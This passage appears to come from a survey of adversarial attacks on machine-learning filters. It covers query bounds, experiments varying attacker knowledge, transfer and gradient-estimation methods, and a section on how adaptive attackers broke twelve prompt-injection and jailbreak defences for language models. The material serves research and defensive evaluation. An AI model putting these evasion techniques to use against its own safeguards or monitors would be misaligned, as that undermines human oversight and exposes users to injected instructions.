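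Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker wants to know whether any disguise costs C or less. With D features, the attacker only needs to test 2D inputs, each of which moves one feature up or down as far as a cost of C allows. If the filter flags all of them, convexity implies that it also flags everything in between, so no disguise costs C or less. If one passes, the attacker has a disguise at cost C. A binary search over C then narrows down the minimum cost.

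For example, suppose there are 1,000 features, and the attacker knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,024 and wants to get within 10% of it. The search takes ⌈log₂(log₂ 1,024 / log₂ 1.1)⌉ = 7 rounds, or at most 2 × 1,000 × 7 = 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features, here 1,000. Their refined version of the search comes closer to this lower bound.

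If the passing set is convex, the number of queries the method needs grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. These theorems call that efficient because it is polynomial, but 1,000 features would take around 10¹⁵ queries, far too many for a spammer. When the flagged set is convex and the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance instead of by their sum, the search can take exponentially many queries. How well the same hidden filter resists attack may therefore depend on how the attacker measures changes, which the defender doesn't control.

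### How many queries an attack must use

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a spectrum. Each query reveals a little more about the classifier, and an attacker with unlimited queries eventually learns everything it does. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as a white-box attacker could, with 99% probability. Their attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, and lacks only the particular training examples and any random choices made in training. A lower bound on the queries this attacker needs also holds for attackers with less knowledge or computing power.

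In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) used a stricter definition, in which the attacker must find an adversarial example whenever one exists. They also found that if such an attacker needs few queries, the defender needs relatively few training examples to learn a robust classifier.

The main bound in Głuch and Urbanke comes from counting. After q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can have received at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can choose among at most 2^q plans for altering inputs. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a fraction s of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs 2^q × s ≥ 1 − κ, which gives

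q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

The same argument works for the word filter if the good words are equally likely to be any 20 of the 1,000. A fixed pair of words succeeds with probability s ≈ 1/2,630, so an attacker who wants to find a two-word disguise with 99% certainty needs at least log₂(0.99 × 2,630) ≈ 11.3 queries, which rounds up to 12. The halving method uses 20, so the best possible method needs between 12 and 20 queries.

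The formula also covers transfer. If one plan works against nearly every classifier that training could have produced, s is close to 1 and the bound drops to zero. The attacker can work out the plan offline and use it without querying the model. Hiding the parameters then gives no protection, because the attack doesn't depend on them.

Withholding a model's details gives much protection only if the boundary between the classes is hard to predict, and some learning algorithms produce less predictable boundaries than others. Głuch and Urbanke studied an artificial task with data on two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has a boundary with many local irregularities. To come close to white-box performance, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. A linear classifier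 on the same task has a straight boundary, which an attacker can locate with two binary searches regardless of the size of the training set.

They also considered data on two concentric spheres in d dimensions and a simple neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. For a simplified model of this network, the bound is proportional to d. They expect an attack with roughly d² queries to succeed, because it takes about d² numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

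They also prove that an accurate classifier automatically gets some protection if its errors are unpredictable. If it errs on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs and a white-box attacker could cause errors on a fraction η, a black-box attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. The constant C limits how far the chance of an error at any one input can exceed δ. With one error in a million, η = 0.5 and C = 1, the guaranteed minimum is 18 queries, which few attackers would notice.

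A defender can deliberately add unpredictability. Głuch and Urbanke describe a general defence that randomises an existing classifier and at most doubles its error rate. But it is guaranteed to withstand k queries only if the attacker's changes are smaller than the gap between the classes by a factor of about k√d, where d is the number of values in each input. With 10,000 values and only ten queries, that factor is about 1,000. They say that a practical defence whose guaranteed number of queries grew exponentially with d would arguably solve the problem, but theirs falls far short of that.

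### Ranking attackers by what they know

Attackers differ in the kinds of information they have, which query counts don't measure. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) gives a formal way to compare these kinds of information. It represents each one as an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the information on request. One oracle dominates another if, roughly, an efficient program can compute the second oracle's output from the first's. An attacker with the parameters can compute the model's scores, and an attacker with the scores can see which label scores highest, so parameters dominate scores and scores dominate labels. Knowing the exact architecture likewise dominates having a list of possible architectures that includes it.

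This gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. For example, an attacker who knows only the architecture can't be ranked against one who only receives scores, because the first can't compute scores without the parameters and the second can't in general work out the architecture from the scores. An attacker with both has a combined oracle, which ranks above either one alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum order information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defences separately, so two attackers have no overall ranking if each is ahead in a different category.

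The gaps in the ranking reflect differences between targets. In the word filter, suppose one spammer can't send queries but has a list of 40 words that includes all 20 good ones. Any 22 words from the list must include at least two good ones, so this spammer succeeds on the first try by adding 22 words to the message. Another spammer has no list but can send queries, and after 20 tests needs to add only two words. Which spammer is better off depends on whether extra words or test messages are the bigger drawback.

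Even when two oracles can be ranked, the ranking compares only the content of their answers. The framework records the number of remaining queries separately. Scores rank above labels, but an attacker who can obtain ten scores isn't clearly better off than one who can obtain ten thousand labels.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared published attacks on image classifiers and found that the value of one kind of information depends on what else the attacker has. Training data adds little to a white-box attack but is crucial for building a substitute model. One transfer attack that used the target's training data and training procedure caused errors on 93.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 95.6% to 100% for white-box attacks. This small gap isn't very reliable, because none of the networks had defences and the attacks were allowed different amounts of change to the images.

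Their comparison of defended networks is harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they report an average error rate of 47.5% for a transfer attack and about 42% for two white-box attacks, which would suggest that attackers do better with less information. But the five figures behind the 47.5% average to 42.5%, so the higher number is probably an arithmetic error. They also ran the transfer attack on different networks from the white-box attacks, whereas a proper comparison of what attackers know would keep the target fixed.

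### Limits that come from computing power

Most of these results don't account for the defender's computing power, which can matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. Głuch and Urbanke cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for certain tasks. More recent theoretical work applies cryptography to filters that screen the input to a larger model. If the filter has much less computing power than the model, an attacker may be able to disguise a request so that the model can recover it but the filter can't, and keeping the filter's parameters secret wouldn't prevent this. These proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they show that no filter of this kind can be perfect, but not that an ordinary one will fail often.

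### What the proofs leave out

Query counts weight every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a flagged query is worse for the attacker, because it can lead the service to slow down or suspend the account. In the word filter example, the spammer who tests words one at a time sends about 95 messages, and the filter flags about 93 of them. If the provider closes an account after ten flagged messages, that spammer needs about ten accounts, while a spammer using the halving method needs at most two. Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing decision-based attacks on images also send many queries that a security system would flag. They designed attacks that send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, although some need far more queries in total. Nelson and colleagues had already noticed that searching outward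 from the intended attack, as their own method does, makes the attacker's purpose easier to guess. They set this problem aside because they wanted to study the best possible attack.

The theorems also assume the attacker can submit any point in feature space. A real spammer has to write an email and may not know how the filter turns it into features. Lowd and Meek call their version an idealisation and leave open what an attacker in the no-query setting could learn by observation alone.

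The most important gap in these proofs for current systems is that they don't cover deep networks. The guarantees from Nelson and colleagues don't apply because neither the inputs a deep network flags nor those it passes generally form a convex set. The lower bounds from Głuch and Urbanke cover simple classifiers on artificial data. Researchers have measured how many queries particular attacks need against neural networks, but these measurements give only upper bounds on the number required, since a better attack could need fewer.

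Finally, most of these proofs assume that the target stays the same while the attacker studies it. Lowd and Meek ask, but don't answer, whether knowledge that defeats a spam filter today will still help tomorrow if the filter's owner retrains it frequently. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated play. In each round, the spammer trained a substitute model on the current filter's verdicts and used it to choose good words, and the filter then adapted. The two sides never reached an equilibrium. When the spammer used certain words heavily, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped those words and the filter went back to treating them as good, so its performance alternated between two levels. The simulated spammer received new verdicts every round without restriction, which a provider that bans accounts would not allow.

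## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

The proofs cover only simple classifiers, so measuring how much missing information hinders an attack on a deep network requires experiments. The cleanest design is to attack the same target several times, varying how much the attacker knows. These experiments usually include a white-box attacker, for a reason that comes from cryptography.

### Why test against an attacker who knows everything

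In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, so a design that many people use won't stay secret for long. A key is short and quick to replace, and cryptographers can calculate how many guesses it would take to find one. Security engineers have since applied Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond ciphers, and they dismissively call protection that depends on a secret design "security through obscurity".

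The principle doesn't require anyone to publish their design. A company can test its filter against people who have the source code and still keep the code secret from everyone else. Secrecy can also help, since working out the design takes an attacker time and may attract attention. The problem is relying on secrecy, because the defender can't easily measure how much it delays attackers and may not notice when the design leaks.

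It's less clear what should count as the key in a machine learning system. The parameters are the obvious candidate, but replacing them takes another training run, and every answer a service gives reveals a little about them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries. This leaves the developer free to keep the parameters secret. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite Kerckhoffs for a similar rule. They want a test to measure the strength of the defence, not the limitations of whoever attacked it.

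In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) test an attacker who knows a detector's trained parameters. They agree with the usual objection that real attackers are unlikely to learn these, but use the test as an upper bound on the damage. Carlini and Wagner use such bounds to reduce testing, because if a white-box attacker fails against a defence, there is no need to test less-informed ones.

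This reasoning holds only if the white-box attack is the best possible attack. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, researchers can find the best attack exactly by changing the features with the largest weights first. For a neural network, they have to search for an attack, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no attack would succeed.

A worst-case test can also understate the value of a defence that stops most of the attackers a company faces. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

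### Malware detectors with hidden parameters

Biggio and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2013, using detectors of malicious PDF files. They collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, trained the detectors on half, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. The detectors counted occurrences of about 100 keywords that describe a PDF's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file.

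The white-box attacker had the trained detector. The grey-box attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target detector, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. When a linear detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files, the white-box attacker almost always evaded it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The grey-box attacker succeeded only slightly less often.

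Hiding the parameters and the training data therefore gave this detector very little protection. However, the conditions favoured the grey-box attacker, whose 100 files came from the same collection as the target's, and a linear detector with about 100 features has few parameters to estimate. Access to the target's answers made little difference. Substitutes trained on the files' true labels did about as well, because the target labelled almost all of the files correctly.

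Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, even against the white-box attacker, largely because of a weakness in the attack. Their gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, so the attack stopped after a few steps without evading the detector. Biggio and colleagues then added their term that pulls a file towards known legitimate ones. This gave the attack a direction to follow, and it evaded the networks far more often.

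Demontis and colleagues compared more levels of knowledge, using a detector of malicious Android apps called Drebin. Drebin is a linear classifier whose features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. The data consisted of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten repetitions, 30,000 apps went into training the target and another 30,000 were available to the attackers. There were five attackers:

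- one who sends malware unchanged,
- one who knows nothing about Drebin and scrambles the malware's code with DexGuard, a commercial tool for protecting legitimate apps,
- a "mimicry" attacker, who knows the features and makes malware resemble a collection of benign apps,
- a grey-box attacker, who also knows the learning algorithm and trains a substitute,
- a white-box attacker.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detectors still caught at least 90% of the malware scrambled with DexGuard. The white-box attacker cut Drebin's detection rate to 60% by changing just two features. DexGuard alters far more of an app, but it leaves alone most of what Drebin examines. The white-box attacker did better because they knew which changes mattered.

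Mimicry was less effective than the better-informed attacks. But after enough changes, it gave malware almost the same features as benign apps, so no learning algorithm could separate them well. An attacker can make up for missing knowledge with more changes, as long as the app still works. Demontis and colleagues simulated the changes and warn that making many of them to a real app could break it.

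Demontis and colleagues also built a hardened version of Drebin by limiting how large any weight could become. Changing one feature could lower the score by about 2.5 in the ordinary version and by 0.5 in the hardened one. The white-box attacker now had to change fifteen features, up from two, to bring detection down to 60%. The researchers call this an improvement of about ten times, though it is closer to seven and a half.

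Limiting the size of the weights during training also reduces the harm if they leak. If every weight were the same size, an attacker who already knew which features count for and against an app would gain nothing more from learning the exact values.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

A defender can hide a defence's parameters or hide the defence itself, and Carlini and Wagner's 2017 experiments on image classifiers make it possible to estimate the value of each. They tested each of ten detectors against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one with white-box access.

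All three relied on the same basic attack, which looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here x is the original image, t is the wrong label the attacker wants and Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i. The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once t leads by κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by trying several.

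Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had trained one of the detectors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding an eleventh label for adversarial images. The detector caught 98.5% of the images that the unaware attacker made against the undefended network. The network gave the correct digit for half of the rest, so fewer than 1% of these attacks worked.

The white-box attacker ran the same attack on the defended network and succeeded every time. The mean distortion, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, was 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

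Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who did not know the model's parameters. They split the training images in half and trained a defended network on each half. The attacker had full access to one network and used it as a substitute for the other. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3.

Knowing about the detector therefore raised the success rate from under 1% to 98%. Knowing the parameters as well added only two percentage points but cut the distortion by more than half. The lower distortion could matter to an attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed, since Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice changes to these digits at a distortion of about 3.8.

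However, hiding the parameters increased the required distortion about equally with or without the detector. Against an undefended network, an attacker without the parameters needed a distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a white-box attacker. The comparison is a little rough because the networks in the hidden-parameter tests had only half as much training data.

Attacking a separate detector takes more preparation, because the image has to fool two networks at once. Zhitao Gong and colleagues had trained a detector D of this kind, whose raw score Z_D is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier F, which has N labels, in a single function G with N + 1 scores:

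- G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the ordinary labels, i = 1 to N,
- G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for an additional "adversarial" label.

Suppose the highest score for any digit is 10. If the detector's score is 0.5, the "adversarial" label gets 1.5 × 10 = 15 and wins. If the detector's score is −0.5, that label gets 5 and the digit wins. Any image that G assigns to a digit has therefore passed the detector, and the attacker can treat G as one ordinary network. The attack on G succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

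The choice of function strongly affects the result. One detector used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It ran each image through the network about 30 times and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 75% of the unaware attacker's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a joint function like G, and it still caught 60% of the images. They realised that the detector's part of the function varied too widely in size for any value of c to work. They then looked for images that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. A researcher who stopped after the first attempt could have reported that the defence withstood a fully informed attacker.

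Dropout was also the only one of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". On MNIST the white-box attack needed a distortion of 3.68. Without the parameters, the same method succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. Knowing the parameters helped less here because even a white-box attacker can't predict which parts of the network will be off, and so has to find an image that fools many versions of it. An attacker using a substitute model has much the same task. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the random choices act as a key that the defender changes for every image.

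Attacks on two other detectors show that it also matters which details the developer hides. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues built a detector that examines the classifier's inner layers. An attacker who had the classifier, but only a substitute for the detector, succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with 28% more distortion. The other detector compared each image with the training data. An attacker with only 5% of that data, none of which the defender had used, needed no more distortion than the white-box attacker.

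None of the ten detectors withstood the white-box attacks. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. Their developers claimed that nearly all of them withstood white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

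Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. The network can still make mistakes on slightly altered images, but a standard attack won't find them.

To get around this, Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards and replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Against defences that make random changes to an image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacker in these tests knew every parameter but still had to work from an approximation, much as an attacker with a substitute model does.

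The table gives the share of images each network still classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Attack in the original paper | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression (strongest version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
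| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images before classifying them | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. The version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't depend on a useless gradient. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, more than thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training.

The thermometer paper's own results had contained a warning sign. Its white-box attack left the network with 80% accuracy, but images made on a different network and transferred to this one reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a well-designed white-box attack should never do worse. When a white-box attack does do worse, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the defence is hiding the gradient. They suspect the same when a one-step attack does better than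 one with many steps, or when an attack that can change an image without limit sometimes fails.

Experiments that compare attackers with different levels of knowledge are easy to misread. If black-box attacks do as well as white-box ones, secrecy may make little difference, or the researchers may have run a weak white-box attack.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has repeated these mistakes. Developers test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack that nobody has adapted to it, and report that almost no attacks succeed. The defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act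 against its user.

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, using whichever methods seemed most promising for each. One method used gradients, and another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. A third was an automated search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

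| Type of defence | Success rate of the automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 96–98% |
| Extra training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 76–95% |

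MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier in 2025, when Qiusi Zhan and colleagues adapted attacks to eight defences against prompt injection and got past each one more than half the time.

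The MELON result is the most useful measure of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise some text. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search MELON's paper and implementation, it found injections that behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

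Knowing the defence gained the attacker 19 percentage points, far less than the gain of over 97 points against Grosse's image detector. The difference is probably due to feedback, because Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker never tried an image on the defended network. The attacker searching against MELON could try an injection on the defended system, see the result and revise it, and so could find a way past the defence without knowing how it worked. Hiding a defence's design may therefore achieve little if attackers can keep testing against it. This result covers only one defence and one underlying model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

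There is less evidence on the value of knowing a model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker, which used the model's outputs and probabilities, succeeded 98% of the time. Both Nasr and colleagues and Rando and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable on text. Full access to a language model's parameters therefore seems to help attackers less than full access to an image classifier's, at least until someone finds a better way to use it.

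The attackers had advantages that a company could take away. The search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score, and the human participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions. The attackers also had effectively unlimited computing power. The success rates show that the defences can fail, but not what breaking them would cost an attacker who had to pay for each attempt and might lose the account.

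### Replications and replies in 2026

Later results on newer models mostly support the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues that fixed attacks give a misleading picture. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models that browse the web for a user, on 1,024 tasks with instructions hidden in the pages. The original injections worked on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts alone. The attacks on Sonnet 5 worked less often when the goal was to change something in an application (7.9%) than when it was to alter the model's answer (40.57%).

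*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how quickly attacks go out of date. Fixed prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks people had written for a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The one adaptive attacker with public code also had very little success, even against older models.

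The DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, in which several teams of AI agents share notes and revise each other's best attempts. They tested it on 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker tried to make a model take a harmless but unrelated action, so that the model couldn't pass just by recognising that the action was dangerous. All the models became much less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. A model that withstands today's best-informed attacker may therefore fail against a more capable one with the same knowledge. Kurakin and colleagues also cite recent work by Hofer and colleagues, who found gradient-based attacks less effective on larger and newer language models.

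A few defences have held up better, mostly ones that don't leave the decision to a language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports black-box attacks lasting 500 rounds, in which the attacker tried to make a model disclose confidential text. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds, so they would have passed a test of 200 rounds. A filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Because these attacks were black-box, someone who knew the filter's rules might still be able to get around it.

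Progent is a defence that operates outside the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), its developers designed attacks against it and reported success rates of only about 0.5% to 4.2%. But developers may not attack their own work as hard as others would, and nearly all of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

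*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard. It describes a defence that should prevent hidden instructions from authorising any action, whatever the attacker knows, and tests it against attackers ranging from black-box to white-box. None of their 12 attempts to authorise an action succeeded, but on their own, these results are consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%. The stronger evidence is a proof that such instructions can't authorise an action, together with an exhaustive check of the possible cases.

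## How attacks work without the model's details

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradient needs another way to decide how to change an input. Without access to the target, the attacker can use a different model's gradient. If the target answers queries, the attacker can estimate its gradient from the scores it returns, or search by trial and error if it returns only final decisions. Researchers have developed these methods mostly on image classifiers. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks on such classifiers and retested some of them under the same conditions.

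### Using another model's gradient

A transfer attack is developed on a substitute model and needs no queries to the target before the real attempt, so it also works in the no-query setting. The attacker needs computing time and either suitable training data or a ready-made model that resembles the target.

The fast gradient sign method shows how close the resemblance has to be. The attacker changes each pixel by ε in the direction sᵢ (+1 or −1) that the substitute's gradient indicates. If gᵢ is the target's own gradient for that pixel, the target's error rises by about

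ε · Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ.

A white-box attacker gets every sign right and raises the error by ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Suppose all the gᵢ are the same size and the substitute gets 60% of the signs right. The 40% that are wrong cancel an equal number of the right ones, which leaves 20% of the white-box effect. If only half the signs are right, they cancel completely and the attack has no effect.

The entries of a real gradient differ in size, so some signs matter much more than others. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of entries was enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time. A substitute model can therefore get the signs wrong for most pixels and still be useful.

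The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data learn to rely on similar features. If two networks both recognise cats partly by the texture of fur, a change that disturbs that texture will affect both. In line with this, Suya and colleagues report that attacks can succeed much less often when the substitute's training data overlaps less with the target's.

An attack can also exploit quirks of the substitute that the target doesn't share, much as a model can learn accidents of its training data. To reduce this problem, researchers average the gradient over successive steps or neighbouring regions of the image, or shift and resize the image between steps. They also attack several substitutes at once, or attack a network's inner layers, where they expect the features to be more general.

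Suya and colleagues tested many of these variations on ImageNet networks, using four substitutes with different architectures and letting each pixel value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the goal was to cause any wrong label, almost every attack succeeded against ordinary networks. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder, and the results depended heavily on how many steps the attack ran. One method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with more steps. Many published comparisons stop every attack after the same number of steps, which puts methods whose steps are quick to compute at a disadvantage.

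An attacker who can't query the target has trouble knowing when to stop. In these tests, the examples fooled all the substitutes almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and climbing. Against one adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps, although the attack kept making progress on the substitutes. An attacker who sees only the substitutes can't tell whether more steps would help against the target.

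### When examples fail to transfer

Many transfer experiments give the attacker the target's training data, which few real attackers have. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the target. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance (the proportion of training examples in each class). Each can match or differ between the substitute and the target, which gives eight cases.

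The team set three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google. On each set they trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) at four levels of balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, for a total of 72 models. They then ran seven computed attacks against every model, using every model for the same task as a substitute, and tried six simple image changes, such as blurring, that need no model. This came to 12,960 tests.

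Attack success fell most when the substitute and target models had different architectures. The computed attacks came close to failing in that case, but worked much better when the architectures matched. The best one, which was designed to transfer between models, almost always succeeded on the men-and-women task in four of the eight cases.

When the architectures differed, the simple changes often worked just as well. Across all cases, they beat the computed attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task. The most effective simple change was covering part of the picture with a black square, which is easy to notice. The computed attacks weren't always subtle either, since the study accepted similarity scores as low as 0.4, where 1 means identical.

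When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, its members were easy to pass off as the common class, but the reverse was very hard. This favours attackers, because malware and hate speech are usually the rare class and attackers want them to look ordinary.

The evidence on data source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues conclude that collecting one's own data may reduce success, but the comparison they describe is between attacks from Bing models on Google models and attacks in the other direction. The attacker's data source differs from the target's in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much using the same source would help. Two search engines may also return fairly similar pictures of cats, while a company's private data could differ much more from anything the attacker can collect.

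Attacks transferred best on the task that was hardest for the models, which is a concern for filters that already make many errors. Demontis and colleagues argued in 2019 that attacks transfer best from simple substitutes because those models have steadier gradients, but the smallest network here, ResNet18, wasn't always the best substitute.

A later study found that a difference in architecture reduced the attacker's success much less. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors of faked faces, all trained on the same collection of videos. Their strongest attack, a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method, succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had the target itself and 89.8% when the attacker used a substitute with a different architecture. The one-step version's success rate fell from 71.7% to 56.5%. The two studies differ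 in task, networks and limits on distortion, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

Serrano and colleagues also report "cross-dataset" success rates of 65.1% and 66.7%. They measured these by attacking pictures from a second collection, but the substitute models were still trained on the target's training data. The rates therefore provide little evidence about how well an attacker without that data would do.

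Defenders can use transfer too. Training the detectors on adversarial examples made with several architectures cut the average success rate of attacks made with a different architecture from 68.7% to 14.4%, but on the second collection the same training only reduced it from 55.8% to 54.1%.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns its confidence in each label, the attacker can measure the gradient directly. The method of finite differences nudges one pixel value up and then down and compares the scores:

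∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score for the correct label, h is a small amount, and eᵢ indicates that only pixel value i changes. This takes two queries per pixel value. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 values and needs 1,568 queries. A 299 by 299 colour image has three values per pixel and needs 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. These queries estimate only one gradient, and an attack usually takes many steps. Suya and colleagues trace the method's use against neural networks to a 2017 attack by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, and the number of queries it needs is now mainly of historical interest.

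Later attacks change all the pixels at once in a random direction u. Two queries show whether the score rises or falls in that direction, and by how much. Averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

ĝ = (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ · [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)] / 2σ

where σ sets the size of the change. The attacker can now choose the number of queries, but a cheap estimate is a poor one. When the entries of u are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation) is typically about √(n/(n + d)), where d is the number of pixel values. For the large colour image, 50 directions cost 100 queries and give a similarity of only 0.014.

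The attacker can do better by considering only coarse changes. If every 13 by 13 block of the image changes as a unit, the attacker has to estimate 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 values instead of 268,203. With the same 100 queries, the estimate then has a similarity of about 0.17 to the best change of this kind. This works only if blocky changes can fool the network, which they often can. According to Suya and colleagues, the key to efficient attacks is finding a small but effective set of possible changes.

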